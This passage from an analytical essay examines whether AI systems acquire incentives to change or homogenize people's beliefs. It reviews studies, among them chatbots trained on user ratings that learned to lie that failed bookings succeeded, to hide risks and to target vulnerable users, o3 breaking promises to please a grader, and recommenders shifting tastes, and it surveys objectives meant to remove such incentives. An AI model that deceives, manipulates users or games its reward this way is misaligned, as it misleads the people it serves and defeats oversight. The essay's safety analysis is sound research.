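The Commission counted 3,201 reported deaths between 1867 and 2000. From 1941 to 1945, pupils died at 4.9 times the rate of Canadian children of similar age. These figures are incomplete because the government destroyed many records. In *Honouring a sacred commitment* (2025), the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation announced 1,143 more verified names, some of which may belong to children the Commission had counted without naming. The Centre also leaves out children who died while attending day schools or residential schools outside a 2006 legal settlement.

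The deaths reflect neglect of the children, and a better-funded program of conversion might have prevented most of them. Other harms came from the conversion itself. John Kistabish left a school in Quebec speaking only French, while his parents spoke only Algonquin, so he could hardly tell them about the abuse he had suffered there.

The policy failed to end Indigenous identity. Only 250 people voluntarily gave up their legal Indian status before 1920, not counting women who lost it by marrying men without it. Many people lost their languages, but Indigenous peoples and cultures survived.

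### Rulers and AI systems

The ruler in the model wants to protect his own place on the line, but an AI that only adds up other people's satisfaction has no place to protect. Suppose this AI governs the invented country for one period from the middle of the line. People are on average 1/4 away from the government, so total satisfaction is highest when *ga*/4 = *C*′(*λ*), which gives *λ* = 0.50, the same level that voters in a single country choose. Like those voters, the AI homogenizes even when nothing threatens it.

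A ruler who is certain to stay in power does nothing, but an AI that is certain to keep its job has a stronger incentive because its horizon is longer, as in the valley. Over *n* periods, its best level of *λ* satisfies *n* × *ga*/4 = *C*′(*λ*). With ten periods, *λ* rises from 0.50 to 0.82. The model's main conclusion, that a threat to the ruler's power gives the strongest incentive, therefore doesn't apply to such an AI. It could apply to an AI with aims of its own that its successor wouldn't share.

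Persuasion by AI may also cost far less than building schools and paying teachers. That would make it easier to meet one of the three conditions for an incentive, that the gain must exceed the cost. In the invented country, lower costs change who homogenizes most.

| Cost of homogenizing | Secure ruler | Ruler facing a 50% chance of democracy | Voters after a secure ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0 | 0.60 | 0.37, in two countries |
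| One tenth | 0 | 0.63 | 0.75, in two countries |
| One twentieth | 0 | 0 | 0.87, in one country |

If homogenizing the population cost a tenth as much, a ruler would start doing it when the chance of democracy was only about 10%, rather than 37%. If it cost a twentieth as much, he could leave it to the voters, who would homogenize enough to stay together. In this model, a majority would choose to use cheap persuasion heavily even without a dictator.

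In the model, people can also deal with their differences by splitting up. Two governments cost twice as much as one, but a chatbot can give millions of people different answers at little extra cost. The AI in the valley can't serve people separately like this, because there is only one forest.

An AI that adds up everyone's satisfaction would also have less reason than a ruler to prefer methods that hurt people far from it, because it counts a minority's suffering as fully as anyone else's. But it is indifferent to how suffering is distributed, so it would choose the method that reduced total satisfaction least, even if all the harm fell on a few people. Canada's officials could ignore the pupils' misery because it hardly affected anything they were trying to achieve. An AI scored on satisfaction throughout would lose points for that misery, though later gains could outweigh the loss if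 the scoring period were long enough.

This gives the AI a reason to avoid force, which makes people unhappy and can backfire. In the model, schooling always brings people closer to the government, but some American states banned German in schools after the First World War and got the opposite result. Fouka and Reich report that the affected children of German immigrants later married within their own group more often, gave their children more German names and were less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. Backlash tends to be stronger where people's identities are strong and the authorities enforce the policy loosely. An AI that persuades by conversation cannot enforce anything, so it might meet the same resistance among devout believers, or it might meet little because it has not taken anyone's child or banned anyone's language.

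Canada's gain from absorbing Indigenous peoples is closer to the town AI's gain than anything in the economic model is. In both cases, a claim on the land disappears along with the belief or identity behind it. Unlike Canada, the AI doesn't need to want the land.

A state could also use AI to make its own population more alike. The ruler's preferences would then matter again, as would the model's conclusions about threatened rulers. Fouka and Reich expect AI to make it cheaper to work a national narrative into every subject and tailor it to each pupil. AI could also make rulers less dependent on teachers. A 1970s experiment in one Finnish municipality introduced a Marxist-Leninist curriculum to fifth graders, but teachers' opposition kept it from the ninth graders.

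Their chapter is speculative, gives no cost estimates, and describes two obstacles. First, states find it harder to measure whether pupils have adopted a belief than whether they have learned mathematics, so an AI would have little data to learn what works from. Second, pupils become alike partly because they all go through the same lessons, which personal tutoring would end. The first obstacle may be smaller for a chatbot that millions of people consult about their own lives, because they tell it what they believe.

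## What experiments with AI systems show

An AI system could learn through training to make people more alike without anyone deciding that it should, unlike a government, which has to decide to do so. Researchers have separately tested whether training on people's reactions teaches a system to change them, whether AI can change deep beliefs, and whether people who use AI become more alike. No experiment appears to have tested all three together.

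### Training on people's reactions

Russell warned in 2019, without measurements, that recommendation algorithms might make users more predictable. He later helped build a simulation of the problem, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The simulation represents a user's taste as a direction on a circle, and users engage more with items close to their taste. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items, the user picks one, and the user's taste then drifts toward whatever would be convenient to like, given what the recommender has been offering. All users start near 130°. In some other parts of the circle users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there.

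One recommender learned to maximize engagement at the current step, and another learned to maximize it over the long run. A third also planned ahead, but its score gave equal weight to engagement as measured by users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives each recommender's total engagement, measured in each of these three ways.

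| Engagement valued by | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but with items that would not have interested its users originally. It drew nearly all users to the same part of the circle. The short-sighted recommender did this too, though much less. Each user had their own recommendations, so the system gained nothing from users being alike. They ended up alike because the same tastes produced the most engagement for every user.

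In this simulation, the recommender has an incentive to change its users and acts on it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the setup so that manipulation would be rewarded, so the result is weak evidence of how often it is rewarded on real platforms. The simulated users' only beliefs are about what the recommender will offer them next.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the same question in language models. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, talk with users played by other language models. These simulated users rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, then repeated the process with more users until the ratings stopped improving. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four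 settings. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

In two of the settings, the chatbot learned to agree with users, endorsing their political views however extreme and encouraging those who wanted to take drugs or steal. These replies earned good ratings from users with their existing views and desires, so the chatbot didn't need to change anyone's mind.

In the other two settings, the chatbot did need to influence what users believed. In one, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. The researchers had arranged that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. In the other, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to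 say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and steered people away from booking instead. This is the behavior in these experiments most like persuading the believers in the town, although it changed people's travel plans rather than their beliefs about what exists. The chatbot couldn't provide what the user wanted, and a user who no longer wanted it had less to complain about. Steering was also harder for the filter to detect as harmful than a plain lie.

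The chatbot could also target particular users. In one version, only 2% of users would reward encouragement to do something harmful, and the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. When safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, the harm fell only slightly, although the chatbot scored better on standard safety tests. An AI that learned to target people this way could try to change the religious beliefs of those whose faith was already wavering, and most believers would not see it happen.

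According to the theory, longer horizons should often strengthen an incentive to change people. Williams and colleagues trained models with horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result neither supports nor refutes the theory. The study also had no real users, and they call their version of the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. It does show that an ordinary training method can teach a model to steer people when ratings reward it.

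Similar agreeable behavior has appeared in a real product. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for people's well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering, and treats flattery as the predictable result of training on labels that reward affirmation. The episode is evidence that training on approval produces flattery outside simulations, but not that it produces a system that changes what people believe.

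*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models pursue the score itself. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

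A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. More training had therefore made the model more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

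This experiment shows neither an incentive to change people nor any effect on them, because the grader was a program whose preferences the model couldn't alter. But it does make one step of the argument more plausible, which is that a model that has learned to look for whatever earns a high score might do the same when the score comes from people's opinions. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the coding tasks they tested.

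Recommender research has moved closer to the conditions of the 2022 simulation. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains an agent against a learned simulator that predicts users' responses from their history. Over long sequences, the agent collected more simulated engagement than a model trained by imitation. This result doesn't show whether the agent changed users' tastes, because it only measures engagement.

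### Whether AI can move deep beliefs

An AI's incentive to change people's beliefs matters little if it can't change them. The most thorough evidence that it can comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024) reports that the discussions had three rounds and that 27% of participants became uncertain of their theory.

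In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then investigated why this works. In two experiments with 2,193 American adults, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average starting rating was about 81.

| Conversation | Average drop in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment, using GPT-4** | |
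| Original design | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment, using GPT-5.2** | |
| Original design | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

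Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, though the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. An AI told only to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as one told to persuade them. These effects occurred without an incentive, since the models were following the researchers' instructions and gained nothing when a participant changed their mind.

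In the second experiment, participants who called their conspiracy theory very important to their view of the world lowered their belief in it by 9.8 points more than the control group. The rest lowered theirs by 14.7 points more, but the difference between these two effects could be due to chance. The effect also did not depend significantly on how religious participants were, but this only means that religious people can change their minds about conspiracies.

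The effect on beliefs about spirits is harder to predict. An AI arguing about a conspiracy theory can usually draw on documents, photographs and expert reports, but it has no similar evidence about whether spirits live in a grove. The drop of 3.8 points without evidence may therefore be a better guide than the drop of 14.6 with it. But people often believe in spirits for reasons that an AI could dispute, such as a man falling ill after he cut down a tree. The size of the effect also varies with the kind of belief. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a related experiment in which belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and belief in other unsupported ideas by only about 6, whether participants thought they were talking with an AI or with an expert.

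Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both increased persuasiveness more than tailoring messages to individuals or using larger models. They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

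Here the developers rewarded persuasion openly, so the study can't show whether a model would learn it from some other goal. It does suggest that an AI scored on changing beliefs would probably get better at changing them and become less truthful with more training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is already more persuasive than a group of competitive debaters that included four world champions. In an election study reported by The Spokesman-Review, chatbots argued for a candidate to voters who hadn't supported that candidate. They won over about 1 in 10 of these voters in Canada and Poland, and 1 in 25 in the United States.

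Chatbots can also shift moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to shift their rating, and had neutral conversations about four others. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

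Lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and stood at 4.7 two weeks later. Strict ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence. But because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, some of the change could have happened anyway, since extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer again. The neutral cases can't rule this out, because their average was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Even so, the study is small, and people can change their view of a nepotistic manager without changing their values. As in the conspiracy experiments, researchers also instructed the chatbot to produce the effect.

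No published experiment appears to have tested whether talking with an AI makes religious people lose their faith. The nearest study examines what AI systems tell people who are thinking of changing religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) wrote to 20 models as someone who had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn to another. They tested all 182 possible conversions among 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and collected 3,640 answers. GPT 5.4, one of the 20 models, rated how encouraging each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7, and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of the answers.

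In answers rated by Israelsen and colleagues, AI models on average encouraged people to become Catholic, Bahá'í or Sikh and discouraged them from leaving those religions. They did the reverse for atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. No model openly pressed anyone to convert. If training had already taught these models that believers are harder to satisfy, they would have made it easy to leave a faith, which is not the pattern found. But the study didn't measure anyone's beliefs, so it shows neither that the models had an incentive to change them nor that they did. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions in general, while most others tended to encourage whatever change the user proposed, which may be flattery.

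A chatbot can also favor a view by what it leaves out. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), researchers found that AI systems encourage people with problems to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam. This omission could make secular advice the default even if nobody gained from it. In online discussions collected by *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a Christian worried about starting to turn to ChatGPT more than to God. Faith might weaken this way without the chatbot arguing against it, though one person's worry doesn't establish that it does.

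Other research concerns exposure to AI rather than conversations with it. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) found that religion declined more where people had more exposure to robots and AI, across countries, regions, members of a community and employees of an organization. The comparisons controlled for wealth, exposure to science and other technology, but most of this evidence is correlational. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, people who read about three advances in AI reported a larger loss of religious conviction than people who read about three other scientific advances. Experiments in a Buddhist and a Taoist temple, summarized in Neuroscience News' *Robo-Religion*, suggest that worshippers who encounter robot preachers are less committed. If these effects are real, no incentive caused them, because no system scored better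 when someone's faith weakened.

### Whether AI use makes people more alike

People can also become more alike by using the same tool. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions saved Americans more effort than Indians, and they made the Indians' writing more Western in both content and style. The model had this effect without an incentive to, because the continuations it rated as likely were Western. The study measured only writing, and someone who accepts a suggestion about a festival may still celebrate it as before.

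An AI can shift everyone's values without making them easier to combine, because the gaps between people stay the same if they all move the same distance in the same direction. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) had participants use one of three commercial language models while they worked out advice. With all three, participants' reported values shifted toward openness to change and personal success, and away from tradition, security and concern for others. The shift had faded by the next task. Participants didn't become detectably more alike in their values or in the advice they wrote. Each participant borrowed words and ideas from their own conversation, which their own questions had shaped.

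Flattery may even drive people apart. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier findings that agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. *SWAY* (2026) summarizes other work in which such models made users more confident in their existing beliefs without bringing them closer to the truth. If believers and unbelievers in the town each had a flattering assistant, both sides would give their assistants excellent ratings and become surer of themselves, which would make it harder for an AI to choose one road for all of them.

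Chatbots also learn from what people write, and people learn from chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes mathematically how this loop could entrench a false belief. Suppose 100 people and one AI keep updating their beliefs based on each other's. People treat the AI's view as new evidence, although it partly repeats their own. If each side gives the other's view a tenth of its full weight, each person takes on the AI's belief at a tenth of its strength and passes a tenth of that back. Together, the 100 people return the belief to the AI at full strength, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If they trust each other any more than this, each round amplifies the belief, and the whole group becomes confident of something that may be false.

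This model doesn't reward the AI for changing anyone. People become alike because they count the same evidence many times, so this is another effect without an incentive. The result rests on a theorem. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* acknowledges opposing forces but leaves open how they would interact with the loop. The number of users makes a large difference. If a million people instead of 100 all listened to the AI, and it learned from all of them, the loop would amplify beliefs once the users and the AI each gave the other's view more than a thousandth of its full weight.

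In all of these cases the AI serves each user separately. The one well-studied system that has to please a whole group at once is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine," which is designed to write statements that a divided group would endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes how it works. The members first write their opinions on a question. A language model drafts candidate statements, and a second model predicts how much each member would like each one. The system combines these predictions to pick the four best candidates, which the members rank. They then criticize the winner, and the system writes a new version.

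In experiments with 5,734 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred AI-written statements to those of human mediators, rating them clearer, more informative and less biased. Only a little over 56% chose the AI's statement, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants often changed their views toward a shared position. Groups were less divided afterward, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions.

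Tessler and colleagues say the machine was designed to maximize the group's approval, so several people shared one score, and their opinions did converge. The convergence shows an effect on people's opinions, and the objective could also create an incentive to produce that effect. People approve of a statement after reading it, so a statement that changed their minds would earn more approval than one that only described what they already had in common. But nobody has compared the machine with a version whose score couldn't rise when people changed their views. The members may have converged only because they read a fair summary of what everyone thought.

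*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that its revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight. The machine therefore didn't simply pull minorities toward the majority.

The machine's critics object more to its goal than to its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never held that people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing what to optimize and how to aggregate already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that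 AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine's operators could instead ask it to describe where people disagree.

### What a direct test would need

An experiment to test the full claim would need several users with different world models, one score they share, and a measure of how their beliefs change. It would also need comparison groups, because beliefs could change for any of the reasons already described.

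Suppose researchers recreate the town using groups with equal numbers of believers and unbelievers. In each group, an AI talks with the members one by one and then chooses a road. The members rate the result, and the researchers train the AI on the ratings from many groups. They train three versions of the AI, which differ only in how the researchers score them. With the ratings from the original example, each version would gain or lose the following amounts if it changed everyone's beliefs.

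| How the AI earns its score | Score if beliefs stay the same | Change if nobody believes | Change if everybody believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road for the group, rated after the conversations | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| One road for the group, rated by members' original beliefs | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate road for each member, rated after the conversations | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

If all three versions changed people's beliefs equally, the conversations would be changing beliefs without an incentive. If both versions with later ratings changed beliefs more than the version with original ones, the AI would have learned in training to respond to an incentive. To show that the AI gains from people being alike, and not just from their being easy to please, the researchers could look for a system that spreads belief in the spirits, because only the version that chooses one road for the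 group gains from that.

Researchers could also change the aggregation rule. If one unhappy member could veto a road, an AI trying to raise its score should focus on persuading the last holdouts, or spread the belief held by those who would use the veto. Ordinary persuasiveness wouldn't produce this pattern, so finding it would be strong evidence of an incentive.

The members would have to report their beliefs before the conversations, right afterward and some weeks later, since the moral judgments in Hong Kong lasted two weeks but the value shifts were gone by the next task. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who talk with an AI to people who read the same kind of information on a static card. It also counts strengthening a belief, for example from 60 to 90, as a change, which matters because an AI can gain from making people firmer in their beliefs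 and easier to read. The researchers would need to track the average belief and the differences between members separately. They would also have to ask about values and the details of beliefs, or they would miss people who still believe in the spirits but now think the spirits have moved to another grove.

Such a test would need many participants. Costello and colleagues had about 350 people in each of two groups, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a 4.6-point difference in belief. A test of the town would need more than 350 people for each version of the AI, because members of the same group influence one another's outcome and so provide less independent evidence.

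It would also be hard to justify with real believers, since success would mean talking people out of their religion. Researchers could begin with simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did. That would show whether the AI learns to act on the incentive during training, but the researchers would be deciding in advance how easily the simulated believers change their minds. They could instead teach real participants an invented belief, much as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used made-up dietary supplements. Participants would lose nothing they cared about, but an AI that can talk people out of a belief they have just learned might still fail to change one they grew up with.

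## Objectives that remove the incentive and what they leave behind

An AI gains from changing people's beliefs through a causal chain in which its actions change the beliefs and the changed beliefs raise its score. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a way to check a design for such chains. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, with nodes for the AI's decision, its score and other relevant variables, and arrows from causes to effects. An AI has an *instrumental control incentive* over some part of the world if its score would differ if it could choose its effect on that part separately from everything else it does. They prove that a diagram permits this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that part of the world, to the score.

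In the valley with the sacred forest, the AI's conversations affect what the inhabitants believe about their ancestors, which affects how they rate the forest, and those ratings affect the AI's score. Designers can break this chain at the start by keeping the AI away from the inhabitants, but then it can't help them much. Most proposals break it later, so that beliefs may still change but the changes don't affect the score.

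The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. The valley's diagram is the same over six periods, when a campaign against the belief isn't worthwhile, as over seven, when it is. The test also doesn't show why an AI acts as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, and shows that intention requires the same kind of path. Finally, the test doesn't cover side effects, so a design can pass it even if every best policy changes what people believe.

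### Scoring by the original beliefs

Everitt and colleagues apply their test to a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the recommender might stir up strong emotions because it can predict an emotional user's clicks more easily. They suggest instead rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. That model must not learn from people whose opinions earlier posts have changed, so its designers could train it on posts that they showed one at a time.

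In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, this objective is

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ₀),

where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start. In the valley, it makes the campaign against the belief worthless. Ending the belief and then clearing the forest used to bring 1,000 points a period. Scored by what the inhabitants originally believed, it brings −200, while preserving the forest still brings 680. No horizon is long enough to make the campaign pay.

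A reader of a post about this remedy gave an example. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user sees each one only after clicking on the one before. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on any cat post. The chance is only 40% for a first panda post, but anyone who reads it grows fond of pandas and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring 0.97. If the recommender is scored by the user's original opinions, the panda posts count for only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

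The obvious drawback is that the AI also ignores changes of mind that people reach by themselves. If the believers' grandchildren stopped believing for their own reasons, everyone would prefer farmland, but the AI would keep preserving the forest. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the values of a man named Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them.

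The AI may even try to prevent such changes. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his values, the best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stopped believing them by chance, the AI would make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*, and point out that re-recording Bob's values may not help, because by then he would ask to stay as he is. In the valley, regular surveys would also bring back the original incentive, since an AI that planned past the next survey would gain from changing what people say in it.

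Scoring an AI by people's original beliefs prevents it from raising its score by changing how they rate outcomes, but their beliefs can still affect the score through what they do. Suppose that anyone who stops believing in the ancestors starts cutting firewood in the forest. The AI scores higher if the trees stay, and the belief protects them, so the AI gains from keeping people believing.

Sometimes the AI changes a person by giving them what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI scored by his original values encourages him until he becomes one, then keeps him working as a poet even though he hates the life.

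Armstrong and Gorman (2021) point out in *Counterfactual control incentives* that designers also have to decide what else to hold fixed. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger one who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The new player loses, overrates the sword and buys it. Designers could score the matchmaker by how the player originally ranked the swords, but the match also teaches the player about the game, and that knowledge affects purchases too. If knowledge and rankings tend to change together, the matchmaker can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the rankings.

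The same thing could happen in the valley if the designers scored the AI using the inhabitants' original belief in the ancestors and their current fondness for the forest. The AI would gain from making people less fond of the forest, and their belief might well fade too. A member of Everitt's team replied to Armstrong and Gorman that the test identifies only what an AI would influence as a means of raising its score, and that it can still influence other things as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than this reply suggested.

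### Scoring by the beliefs people would have had

An AI could avoid freezing people's beliefs by following the no-action baseline instead. Its objective would then be

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ),

where π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing. At each step, the AI averages the scores that people would give in every cognitive state they might have been in without it.

Suppose that two believers in the valley would lose their belief each period even if the AI did nothing. Preserving the forest scores higher as long as there would have been at least 29 believers had the AI done nothing, so the AI preserves it for 16 periods and then clears it. The AI gains nothing from speeding up the loss of belief. But suppose it has also recorded the elders' stories, and because of them there are still 60 believers after 16 periods. The AI still clears the forest, because there would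 have been only 28 believers had it done nothing. People's actual ratings then add up to −200 a period.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids this particular mistake. Each time the AI makes a decision, it starts from people's present beliefs and estimates how they would develop under a trusted default policy. It then calculates its score as if beliefs will develop that way whatever it does. It also predicts people's behavior from these imagined beliefs, so keeping villagers devout to protect the trees would not raise that score.

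They illustrate the method with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, so an ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot trained with the method calculates its score as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. But if the person has already fallen in, it takes the short path.

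Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, because the robot adapts to accidents without causing them on purpose. In the valley, if a careless lesson had already destroyed the 60 believers' faith, the AI would clear the forest. Such accidents would happen, because systems that learn by trial and error try many things at random. An AI scored against a baseline fixed at the start would not benefit from them, but it would also ignore genuine changes in people's beliefs since then.

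Nobody can observe how people would have developed without the AI. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, even experiments can't determine the effects their method needs without further assumptions, although a simulation can supply them. As rougher substitutes, they suggest using a rule for how beliefs usually change, or having the AI plan as if beliefs will stay as they are now. Either one removes the AI's incentive to change people's beliefs, even if the guess about those beliefs is wrong, though a bad guess makes the AI serve people badly.

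### Forbidding change and shortening the horizon

Designers could instead let the AI score each step by people's actual beliefs at the time, but only allow policies that leave belief change exactly as it would have been. Carroll and colleagues write this as maximizing

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ) subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀).

This constraint rules out the campaign in the valley and anything else that changes beliefs, even by accident. It probably rules out clearing the forest too, since people who saw their ancestors' home disappear would almost certainly change some of their beliefs. It might also forbid a clinic, because a clinic changes how people explain illness. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy it allows is to do nothing.

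An AI could also satisfy the constraint by undoing its own effects. If its school weakened belief in the ancestors, it could hire storytellers to restore the belief to the level it would have had otherwise. The AI would then be constantly influencing people's beliefs to keep them at the baseline.

A short horizon is much easier to impose. The AI picks whatever action has the highest expected value of *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ) and ignores everything after that step. In the valley, a period of campaigning scores 0 and a period of preserving the forest scores 680, so the AI never starts a campaign. It also wouldn't plant a tree, because the benefits come later. The AI still has an incentive to make changes that raise its reward immediately, as clickbait does, and a chatbot that people rate after a conversation can gain from persuading them during it. Retraining on long-term results can also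 undo the short horizon, as with the video recommender.

Another way to stop an AI from benefiting later from how it changes people is to move it to different people. Krueger and colleagues' method swaps recommenders between groups of users at every step, so the one that changes a group isn't the one that benefits. In the valley, this would mean sending the AI to another valley before its converts began to give higher scores. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the recommenders eventually return to the same users, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. When they tried swapping in a simulation, users' preferences drifted less at first but more later, because the swaps eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

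### One standpoint or every standpoint

The objectives so far take people's standpoints from some point in their lives, real or hypothetical. An AI could instead judge everything from one privileged standpoint, θ*, by maximizing

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ*).

Carroll and colleagues cite the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The AI would then gain nothing by changing people's ratings, because their actual ratings would no longer count. But someone still has to say what people in the valley would believe about their ancestors if they knew more.

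If the designers are sure that the ancestors aren't there, the AI clears the forest at once. It gives itself a score of 1,000 per period, while the inhabitants' own ratings add up to −200, and it does not need to convert anyone. If the designers give the ancestors a probability *p* of being there, preserving the forest is worth 2 + 8*p* per person and clearing it is worth 10 − 20*p*, so the AI clears it whenever *p* is below about 29%. The 60 believers have no more influence than the other 40 people, because the AI has replaced all 100 people's beliefs with the designers' estimate.

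Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to consult every standpoint. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

E[Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ) | π] ≥ E[Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ) | π₀] for every reachable θ.

A policy is allowed only if the person would consider it at least as good as inaction from every cognitive state they could end up in. The AI then chooses an allowed policy that no other allowed policy improves on from one of these states without being worse from another. It may still change people, but only in ways they would accept from all of these states.

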